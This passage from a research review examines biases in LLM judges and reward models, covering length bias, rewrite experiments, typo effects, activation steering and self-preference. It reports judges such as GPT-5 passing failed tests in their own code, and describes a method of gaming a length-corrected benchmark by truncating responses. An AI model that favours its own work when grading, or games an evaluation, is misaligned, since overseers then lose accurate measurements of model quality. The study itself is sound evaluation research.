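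The variation that the regression leaves unexplained isn't necessarily noise. Each grader scored each response only once, and separating stable item-level error from random error requires the same grader to score the same response repeatedly. *Skewed Score* uses only simulated data in its examples, which show that the method can recover patterns the researchers planted but provide no evidence about real judges.

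### Predicting preferences at equal length

An earlier method used regression to correct a single bias. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's responses with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge favoured long responses, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. They modelled the log-odds that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

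$$\theta_m-\theta_b + \lambda_m\tanh\left(\frac{\text{length}_m-\text{length}_b}{\text{sd}}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x$$

The $\theta$ terms are the models' general strengths, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\lambda_m$ is the effect of length. The difference in length is divided by its standard deviation and passed through tanh, which levels off, so very large differences count for little more than large ones. The corrected win rate is the average of the predicted probabilities over all the instructions, with the length term set to zero.

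The correction made the benchmark much harder to game. Asking the baseline model for concise or detailed answers had moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but after the correction the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. An older version of GPT-4, which wrote short responses, rose 20 places in the ranking.

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-value for this improvement was 0.07, so chance could explain it. The votes are also an imperfect standard, because Arena's own analysis found that voters tend to reward length too. The closer match suggests that the judge had rewarded length more than people do, but it doesn't show that people's preference for length is justified.

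Chatbot Arena introduced a similar correction, called style control, in August 2024. The site normally ranks models with a Bradley–Terry regression, in which the log-odds of winning equal the difference between two models' strengths. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for the differences in response length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. They divided each difference in length by the two responses' combined length, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between responses of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between responses of 20 and 40. Ranking the models by their strengths alone then amounts to predicting the votes for responses with the same style.

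Length had by far the largest effect of the style features. With style controlled for, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

Arena still uses Bradley–Terry with extra terms for style, according to its *FAQ*. In May 2026, its *Leaderboard Changelog* reported two more biases in votes from ordinary chats that had been converted into comparisons. Voters favoured the response on the left, and models did better if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now includes a term for each bias. But a correction that works for one kind of task may not suit another. In August 2025, Arena made plain Bradley–Terry the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes there differently.

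### Severity, halo and version changes in essay grading

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied a closely related model to real scores. Twelve LLM judges graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also graded 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a 2012 grading competition. Each judge graded each of its essays three times. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the scores.

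Researchers have long used the model, called many-facet Rasch measurement, to study human examiners. In it, the log-odds of an essay getting one score rather than the next lower one equal the essay's quality minus the judge's severity, the criterion's difficulty and two smaller terms. Severity is how strict a judge is in general, like the grader coefficient in *Skewed Score*.

On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below them. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation doesn't change when a judge lowers all its scores by the same amount. Sonnet's root-mean-square error was 243 points, so severity accounts for about 60% of its squared error ($189^2/243^2$). The human scores came from essay-correction websites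 and may be too generous, but the 219-point gap between the two judges doesn't depend on those scores.

Differences in severity between judges accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the ENEM scores. Judges' stable disagreements about particular essays (the grader-by-item term) accounted for another 14.3%, and repeat noise for 7.8%. Averaging repeated scores would reduce only the repeat noise, so most of the variance due to the judges would remain.

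Noise in the human scores can also look like bias in the judges. The judges seemed to compress the ENEM scale, averaging 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below them on the strongest. But people scored some of the lowest-rated essays too low by chance, and an accurate judge would seem generous to these. Each ASAP essay has scores from two people, so Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other's. The compression persisted in two of the four sets of essays, disappeared in one and reversed in one.

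Halo occurs when a grader's overall impression of an essay influences the scores for separate criteria, such as grammar and argument. Sunkavalli measured it by checking whether a judge's scores for different criteria still moved together after the regression accounted for the essay's quality. The pre-registered comparison suggested that the judges showed more halo than trained people, but it used Portuguese essays for the judges and English ones for the people. A later check using the same English essays for both groups reversed the result. The median judge's halo was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.36 to 0.59 for the human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. Asking for each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the halo, from 0.31 to 0.16.

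New versions of a judge also changed the scores:

| Change of judge | Shift in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see a 133-point drop even if its students wrote equally well. Agreement with the human scores also changed measurably in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that it would stay the same across versions and so conceal such shifts. Regrading the same 20 essays with both versions would usually reveal four of the shifts, but detecting the smallest would take about 100.

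Correcting for severity didn't reliably change which judges agreed best with people. The correction matters more when a score has to clear a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays in the sample even though people had passed them. Subtracting its average error, estimated from 100 human-graded essays, reduced this to 10%, but Nova Lite then passed another 16% of essays that people had failed.

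These severity estimates depend on the grading instructions. Rewording the instructions barely changed the judges' severity ranking in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English.

### When longer answers are also better

Suppose that every extra 100 words really adds a point of quality, because longer answers cover more of the question. A perfectly fair judge scores three answers from each of two models:

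| Model | Words | True quality | Fair judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 6 | 6 |
| A | 300 | 7 | 7 |
| A | 400 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 200 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 300 | 7 | 7 |

Model A's answers are a point better on average. A regression on model and length gives a length coefficient of 1 point per 100 words and no difference between the models. An analyst who took that coefficient as evidence of bias would wrongly conclude that a fair judge was biased. Setting the length term to zero would then remove all of A's real advantage. A judge that ignored everything but length and gave 4 points plus 1 for every 100 words would produce exactly the same scores, and so the same regression.

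If a judge's scores rise one for one with quality, the length coefficient is on average

$$\hat{\beta}_{\text{length}} = b + m$$

where $b$ is the judge's undeserved bonus per 100 words and $m$ is the real quality that comes with those words. Adding an expert's rating to the formula can isolate $b$, but only if some answers of the same length differ in quality. In the table, none do.

The same problem can arise in real data. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that style control doesn't account for a link between length and real quality, such as when explaining the reasoning step by step makes an answer both longer and better.

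A developer could exploit the length correction to raise a model's score. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but a basic length correction raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the failures to length. A penalty on large length coefficients lowered it to 12.2%, still over three times the uncorrected rate.

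Whether to remove the effect of length depends partly on what the score is for. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often one model would beat another if their answers were equally long. But someone choosing a model will get answers of its usual length, and if a model's longer answers contain more useful material, the correction hides a real advantage.

It helps to compare the judge's length slope with a human expert's on the same responses, because $m$ is part of both slopes. If both graders respond equally strongly to quality, the difference between the slopes is the judge's extra preference for length. But this is a bias only relative to the expert.

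Experiments that rewrite responses can separate the effect of length from that of quality. Soumik tested five judges on answers padded mostly with filler and on complete answers paired with truncated versions. Claude tended to mark down the padded answers but preferred the complete answer to the truncated one 96% of the time. A regression on only the complete and truncated answers would have made Claude appear strongly biased toward length.

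## Can rewriting a response show what the evaluator rewards?

Rewriting a response can show what the evaluator rewards if the rewrite changes only one attribute, such as length. Any change in the score must then come from that attribute. A regression like the one in length-controlled AlpacaEval adjusts for length statistically, whereas a rewriting experiment changes the length itself. But researchers usually have language models do the rewriting, which also correct typos, tidy the formatting and add facts.

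### The average treatment effect

Let $W$ be 1 if a response has some attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Imagine two versions of each response that are identical except for this attribute, $Y(1)$ with it and $Y(0)$ without it. The average treatment effect is the mean difference between the scores $R$ of the two versions:

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))]$$

A dataset normally contains only one of the two versions. Comparing the average scores of the long and short responses instead also captures the effects of every other difference between the two groups. Suppose a reward model ignores length and deducts 2 points for typos, which occur in 60% of the short responses and 10% of the long ones. Typos lower the average score of the short responses by 1.2 points and that of the long ones by 0.2, so the long responses score one point higher on average even though the treatment effect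 of length is zero.

In *Caesar* (2026), which tests AI agents that research questions on the web, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.47 with output length across all the agents, but −0.13 among the deep-research agents alone. The more thorough agents wrote longer and better reports, which produced most of the overall correlation.

### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to cancel the side effects of rewriting. GPT-4o first rewrites a response to switch the attribute, for example from short to long, with an instruction to change nothing else. It then rewrites the result to switch the attribute back. The method compares the reward model's scores for the two rewrites and leaves out the original.

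One of their examples measures how starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score. The original starts "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scores −7.6. The first rewrite starts "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and scores −5.6. The second restores "It was great", keeps the corrected spelling and also scores −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, that the vowel has no effect, while comparing the original with the first rewrite mixes in the spelling corrections and suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

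If $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ is a rewrite of response $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$, the estimated effect for response $i$ is

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)) & \text{if } w_i = 1\\ R(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)) & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

The average of $\delta_i$ over all responses estimates the ATE. Averaging over only the short responses estimates the effect of lengthening them, which can differ from the effect of shortening long ones.

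Reber and colleagues proved that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. One is that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction. This assumption fails if the rewriter adds a useful example when it lengthens a response and removes one when it shortens a response. A reward model that ignores length but gives a point for each example would then appear to give a point for length.

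The other assumption is that the side effects and the attribute contribute separately to the score. Suppose a reward model gives long responses an extra point only if they have no typos, and half the responses have typos. The true average effect of length is half a point, but both rewrites are free of typos, so the method estimates it at a full point.

### Tests with a known answer

To test the method, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, and varied the share of misspelled words. As the typos increased, the simple comparison and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero.

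In a second test, the evaluator was a sentiment classifier, which should ignore length. The researchers varied the share of positive reviews that were long from half to all. The simple comparison's estimate of the effect of length closely followed this correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while the double-rewrite estimate didn't drift. A sentiment classifier would also ignore any useful examples that the rewriter added, so this test can't show whether such additions distort the estimates.

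On several leading open reward models, the simple comparison showed much larger length effects than the double rewrite. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may come mainly from naive measurement. They also found that a reward model designed to reduce another model's length bias had improved less than first appeared, and may have started to penalize complexity.

The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM, and they show how large the correction can be. The average length effect is 0.019 when each original is compared with its first rewrite, but 0.002 when the two rewrites are compared. One original, an answer about video games written mostly in lower case, scored 0.117. The longer rewrite, which had proper capitals, scored 0.155. The shortened rewrite scored 0.147, so most of the gain came from changes other than length.

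But the second rewrite doesn't always restore the original length. In another of the eight, "Smaller form factors available" became a full sentence about compact devices, and GPT-4o kept much of that sentence when it shortened the answer. If the two rewrites differ less in length than natural long and short answers do, the effect is small partly because the change in length is small.

### How much length bias remains

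Other studies do find a length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and reward, but these could have the same causes as the correlation in *Caesar*. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it uses the double rewrite. It tested four reward models and three LLM judges on 100 questions for each attribute, and found a preference for the longer version in 60.1% of comparisons.

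The average effect could still be small. If score differences follow a normal distribution, a version can win 60% of the time by leading by an average of only a quarter of a standard deviation. With 100 questions, the sampling error could also be as large as 5 points. The rewrites also changed more than length. In a printed example about exercise, the longer version adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a claim about stress hormones.

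Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked people to choose between the same versions, because a model's preference for an attribute is a bias only if it is stronger than the attribute justifies. The models preferred answers in list form 89.5% of the time, far more often than they preferred longer ones. But most people preferred the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than 50% of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon.

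*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect of length. A language model lengthened the worse answer in each pair, from 183 to 375 tokens on average. The error rate of Llama-3.1-8B as a judge rose from 24.9% to 58.5%, then fell to 24.6% when the lengthened answers were cut back to about their original length. The lengthening may also have improved some answers, and there was no second rewrite to cancel this. Still, it is hard to attribute a 34-point increase entirely to side effects.

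So the correlations exaggerate length bias, but some judges do reward added text, especially when there is a lot of it. Removing the effect of length altogether can introduce other errors. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which two corrections for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

### What to compare an edited response with

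As in the swap test, the flip rate after an irrelevant edit needs to be compared with the flip rate when the judge simply repeats the comparison. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds this baseline into CALM, a framework that covers twelve biases. Each judge compared two answers twice without changes and once after an edit, all at temperature 0.7.

Nine of the twelve biases have flip rates. Subtracting the flip rate on repetition leaves the following excess, in percentage points:

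| Edit (CALM's name for the bias) | ChatGPT | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone (sentiment) | 19.4 | 33.7 | 29.9 | 33.9 |
| Claim that most people prefer one answer (bandwagon) | 21.8 | 21.8 | 13.4 | 30.5 |
| Answers swapped (position) | 34.0 | 3.8 | 14.9 | 8.3 |
| Irrelevant remark (distraction) | 19.3 | 12.7 | 13.5 | 3.7 |
| Invented citation (authority) | 24.4 | 1.0 | 13.8 | 5.0 |
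| Author's social identity (diversity) | 22.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 0.1 |
| Added length (verbosity) | 9.8 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Names of the models shown (compassion fade) | 4.4 | −0.2 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Flawed reasoning (fallacy oversight) | 8.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

GPT-4-Turbo changed 14.4% of its verdicts in the baseline, where nothing was different, and 14.5% when the prompt mentioned an author's identity, so the second figure is not evidence of prejudice. The bandwagon, authority and diversity tests used only 150 pairs each, so gaps of less than about 6 points in those tests could be due to chance.

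Added length has a small effect in this table, and some judges preferred the answer without padding. However, the verbosity test used factual questions on which one answer was clearly better. As with position bias, a weak preference for length would change more verdicts when the two answers are closer in quality. The fallacy test is different because flawed reasoning is a real defect, so a judge may be right to change its verdict.

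CALM has no repetition baseline for the remaining three biases. For chain-of-thought, it measures whether step-by-step reasoning makes the judge more accurate. For self-enhancement, and for telling the judge that an answer has been refined, it compares average scores.

Repeating only the unedited comparison can also hide an effect. If a judge prefers answer X with probability $p$ before the edit and $q$ after it, the excess flip rate is

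$$[p(1-q)+q(1-p)] - 2p(1-p) = (q-p)(1-2p)$$

This is zero when $p$ is 0.5, even if the edit raises the judge's preference for X to 90%. If the edited comparison is also repeated, subtracting the average of the two repeat rates leaves $(p-q)^2$, the same quantity as in the swap test. Counting the flips in each direction also reveals the shift.

Repeating a judgment at temperature 0 almost never changes the verdict, so repetition is a poor baseline for judges whose verdicts any small edit can change. A placebo edit is a stricter baseline. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) uses one to study systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It masks the correct answer in one copy of the retrieved text and a random passage of the same length in another, then subtracts the effect of masking the random passage from the effect of masking the answer. In a test of an LLM judge,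 the placebo could be a rewrite that keeps the length, tone and content the same.

### Typing errors that shift verdicts one way

Random changes to a text can cause systematic errors in a judge. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this with judges that look for social stereotypes. "Noise" in that paper means messy typing in the judged text, not random error in the judge.

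Ryu and colleagues used 3,822 responses to questions such as which of two named employees "lacked the stamina". The context often doesn't settle the answer. The judge had to decide whether each response pointed to the first person, the second or neither. They then introduced typos with a 30% chance per word, which they consider close to real user text, and counted how many verdicts changed.

| Judge | From neither to one person | From one person to neither |
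|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Llama began with similar numbers of neutral and one-person verdicts, so the imbalance doesn't come from having more neutral verdicts to change. About 11% of its neutral verdicts changed to one person, while 0.1% of its one-person verdicts changed to neutral. The three open models always chose their most likely output, so ordinary variation between repeated runs can't explain their changes either. GPT-5.4's split between the two directions is consistent with chance.

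The result held across nearly all the question templates and across different random sets of errors. When Ryu and colleagues combined typos with informal spelling and missing punctuation, Llama's changes were mostly towards naming a person on 41 of the 42 templates, and the other was a tie. Each of four random draws of the errors produced 253 to 288 changes in that direction and no more than 4 in the other.

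A study that used Llama to measure stereotyping in social media posts would therefore find too much of it, and adding more posts wouldn't correct the error. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole passage to reach a neutral verdict but can name a person from a surviving fragment. They did not check whether the original verdicts were right, or whether the person named was the one the stereotype would target. The judges may simply have matched a misspelled name to one of the options.

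### Searching for unlisted biases

These experiments all start with a bias that someone has already thought of. BiasScope automates the search for others. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to add one of seven known biases. The judge chooses an answer and explains its choice. When it chooses wrongly, it must explain its mistaken reasoning in more depth, and the teacher uses that explanation to identify possible new biases. The teacher then adds each candidate bias to the worse answers in a separate benchmark, JudgeBench. If the judge's error rate rises, BiasScope adds the candidate to the list of known biases. The search continues for up to four rounds.

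Lai and colleagues found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven open models, including preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that copy the source text exactly. On average, adding the listed biases raised the error rate by 6.9 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 41.7% to 52.5%.

The number of biases BiasScope finds is less reliable than the average effect. BiasScope accepts a candidate bias after any rise in errors, so a candidate with no real effect would pass nearly half the time by chance. It also has no placebo rewrite for comparison, and a capable teacher may improve an answer while rewriting it, which would raise the error rate for every candidate.

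Lai and colleagues tested the effect of length on a different benchmark by cutting the rewritten answers to their original length. The rewrites had raised the error rates of two judges by about 21 points on average, and only 2.2 points of that increase remained after the cut. Lai and colleagues argue that length is not the main cause because some of the increase remained. But cutting the text may also have removed the added biases, so the test doesn't separate their effect from that of length.

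Lai and colleagues also made a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, from 1,178 rewritten pairs that one judge, Qwen3-32B, got wrong in both orders. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of them, which shows that many of the rewrites also mislead other judges. Because the pairs were selected this way, the figure doesn't estimate GPT-4o's error rate on ordinary answers.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test for explanations of a reward model's scores. Adding the supposedly rewarded behaviour to the lower-scoring response must raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response must lower that response's score. Only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests. Training smaller models on the test results raised the share to between 38% and 48%. More than half of the explanations still failed, so a plausible description of a bias is weak evidence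 until someone has tested it.

### Changing the judge's internal activations

Researchers can also leave the response alone and change the judge's internal state. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) first measured how seven kinds of cue affected the scores of seven judges on 4,500 questions. When Llama-3.1-8B was the judge, a note that 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful lowered its score by 1.56 points on a ten-point scale. A note that 92% found it helpful also lowered the score, by about 0.5. Claiming that the answer had been carefully revised raised the score by about 0.8, and adding a few explanatory phrases raised it by about 0.2.

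Xu and colleagues then recorded the judge's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, for answers with and without a cue. From the cases in which the cue moved the score by more than a set threshold, they estimated a direction $v$ in which the activations shifted. They changed the activations $h$ at one layer to

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and let the judge finish. Adding the direction to a clean answer's activations produced a biased score. Subtracting it for an answer with a cue brought the score back close to normal. A random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, so the result isn't just what happens when someone disturbs a network. The direction for a different bias had a partial effect, which suggests that the biases overlap.

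The same directions help predict which cues will lower a score. On three benchmarks that Xu and colleagues had not used to find the directions, a simple predictor using them had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

This method requires access to the judge's weights, and Xu and colleagues applied it to three open models. It shows that changing the direction is enough to change the score, but not that biased scores normally arise that way. Someone also has to name the cue first. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), whose method changes individual neurons in reward models, also requires this. It covers five surface features, including length and bold text, and it is unclear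 whether the method works for others.

### Training reward models on rewritten pairs

Rewrites can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues added a known bias to rejected responses and trained reward models to keep preferring the better ones. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the training overcorrected preferences that had not been too strong.

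*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that doesn't need a list of biases. A language model names the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It is also trained on pairs of answers matched with an unrelated question and labeled "tie". Neither answer is relevant to that question, so any preference between them must come from features such as length or style.

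If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the loss for an ordinary pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which falls as the better answer's lead grows. For a tie it is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

which is lowest when the scores are equal.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, reached 82.5%. Much of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety questions, where it led by 12.4 points. On difficult chat questions it did worse than RRM in three of six comparisons.

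Crome was still quite sensitive to surface changes. On reWordBench, which paraphrases answers or adds irrelevant text without changing their meaning, its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower. In best-of-32 sampling, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and a standard reward model's choice 22% of the time, with the rest tied. The judge may have its own biases, and picking among 32 responses puts much less optimization pressure on a reward model than training a policy against it.

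## Is self-preference a bias or an effect of noise?

Self-preference can be either a bias or an effect of noise. A judge that prefers its own answer to a better one may be favouring itself, or it may be guessing because it can't tell which answer is better. Controlling for guesswork removes most of the self-preference that earlier experiments measured. Even with that control, some judges, mostly larger ones, still favour their own output, and in some experiments others penalise their own.

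### Subtracting true quality

The earliest tests counted how often a judge chose its own text. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models preferred their own summaries of news articles, and that models better at recognising their own writing preferred it more strongly. But Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that a strong model judging its own text against a much weaker model's could correctly choose its own every time.

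Later experiments therefore checked the judge's choices against an answer key or the judgments of other models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used other models and concluded that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct may have scored its own answers highly because they were better. It also found some self-preference in models that had only been pretrained, so the later training that turns a model into an assistant can't be the only cause.

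Roytburg and colleagues call self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer really is better and illegitimate when it is worse. Let Acc be the share of questions on which the judge's answer beats a rival's. LSP is the probability that the judge votes for itself on those questions, and ILSP is the probability that it does so on the rest. The judge's rate of voting for itself then exceeds its true win rate by

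$$\text{Bias} = (1-\text{Acc})\cdot\text{ILSP} - \text{Acc}\cdot(1-\text{LSP})$$

The first term is the credit the judge gives to its own worse answers, and the second is the credit it withholds from its own better ones. Several studies use ILSP alone to measure harmful bias.

### How guessing imitates self-preference

ILSP can't fall below zero, so every wrong verdict on questions where the judge's answer is worse counts as self-preference. Suppose a judge's answer is better on 70% of questions, and the judge picks it on 95% of those. On the other 30% the judge picks at random, so ILSP is 0.5. The judge then votes for itself on 81.5% of all questions, although its answer is better on only 70%. The bias is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.115, even though authorship played no part in any verdict.

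The judge is especially likely to guess on these questions because it has already failed to answer them well. A model that can't solve a problem will often fail to recognise a correct solution.

Roytburg and colleagues control for this with what they call an evaluator quality baseline. They replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also loses to the same rival answer, and have the judge compare again. For each question, let $p_{\text{own}}$ be the probability that the judge votes for its own losing answer, and $p_{\text{other}}$ the probability that it votes for the replacement. Averaged over the questions, the excess self-preference is

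$$\text{Excess} = \mathbb{E}[p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{other}}]$$

The question is equally hard in both comparisons, but the judge wrote neither answer in the second. If the judge is guessing, it will vote for the losing answer half the time in each comparison, so the difference between the two rates will average zero. A judge that favours itself will vote for its own losing answer more often than for the other one.

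Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments with this baseline. In the table, the fourth column is the third minus the excess they report.

| Judge | Task | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Excess (points) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | AlpacaEval | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 | 1,370 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
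| Gemma-2-27B | MATH-500 | 42.7% | 41.3% | +1.4 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU (exam questions) | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU (exam questions) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | XSum (news summaries) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B looked almost equally biased before the correction. But Qwen chose other models' worse answers just as often as its own worse answers, so it was judging badly rather than favouring itself. Gemma chose its own worse answers twice as often as other models' worse answers.

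### How much of the effect was noise?

The paper's abstract and introduction describe its headline figure of 89.6% differently. The abstract applies it to the results that remain statistically significant, while in the introduction it is the average share of measured self-preference that the judge's uncertainty accounts for. The main results table supports the introduction, since the figure is the average percentage reduction across 50 combinations of judge and task, leaving out four for news summaries.

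Averaging percentages in this way gives a combination with 20 examples as much weight as one with 2,000, and some of the reductions exceed 100% because the excess was negative. The same 50 results are easier to interpret in percentage points. On average, judges voted for their own worse answer 38.8% of the time, 4.8 points above the baseline.

The excess varied widely between judges. It remained significant in 28 of the 54 combinations and tended to grow with the size of the judge. Among Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, the share of votes for their own worse answers fell from 49.8% for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 22.3% for one with 32 billion, but the excess rose from −0.2 to 11.9 points. The small judges were mostly guessing, and this may explain why *Beyond the Surface*, which did not use the baseline, found less self-preference in larger models.

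The baseline ensures that both answers lose to the same rival, but it doesn't guarantee that they are equally bad. The replacements for GPT-4's news summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, which may have written better summaries. GPT-4 could therefore have favoured its own summaries and still shown a negative excess.

An excess above zero can also arise without self-preference. A judge that made a mistake when answering may make the same mistake when grading, and would then accept that answer from any model. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues kept only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B still favoured their own versions by an average of 8 to 13 points across mathematics, programming and exam questions, while the other eight judges did not.

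The right fix depends on whether the judge is guessing or favouring its own answers. Switching to an equally capable judge from another company removes the problem if the cause is favouritism, but it won't help with guessing, because the new judge will guess too.

### Grading against objective criteria

Newer evidence suggests that self-preference can be large even when every criterion has a checkable answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve judges decide whether responses met individual criteria, and used programs to determine the correct verdicts. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, each criterion was a test that the submitted program should pass.

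Their measure compares a judge's errors on its own failures with its errors on other models' failures:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failed criteria that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it passes}}$$

GPT-5 marked as passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, compared with an average of 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed, a ratio of about 20. The ratio was 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.03 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.83 for Qwen3 235B. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were close to 1.

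Dividing by the judge's error rate on other models' work corrects for general leniency but not for differences in difficulty, and a capable model's bugs may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B, 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B, so the difficulty of the tests explains only part of the effect.

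This experiment does not compare how GPT-5 judges the same bug in programs by different authors. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and GPT-5 may overlook a bug because of the misunderstanding that led it to write the bug. It would then pass the same program from any author. The results are also less certain than the 337 failed tests suggest, because one bug can fail many tests and the confidence intervals treat each test as independent.

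Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded on partly subjective criteria. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than its general leniency would predict. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points more, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself no extra points. The reference was a majority vote of five LLM judges, so some of these gaps could reflect different standards rather than favouritism.

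### Length, familiarity and self-recognition

Pombal and colleagues tested three possible causes, starting with length. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio rose from 0.9 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own outputs to 5.3 for the longest. Long programs are harder to check, so the rise may be another effect of difficulty.

Familiarity might also explain self-preference. A language model's own text is predictable to it, which researchers measure as low perplexity, and *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges tend to rate low-perplexity text more highly. If familiarity were the whole explanation, a judge would treat equally familiar outputs alike, whoever wrote them. Among the quarter of outputs most familiar to each judge, the ratio was 0.94 on IFEval and 1.03 on HealthBench, but 1.48 on LiveCodeBench. Familiarity therefore doesn't fully explain self-preference on programming,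 where the effect was largest.

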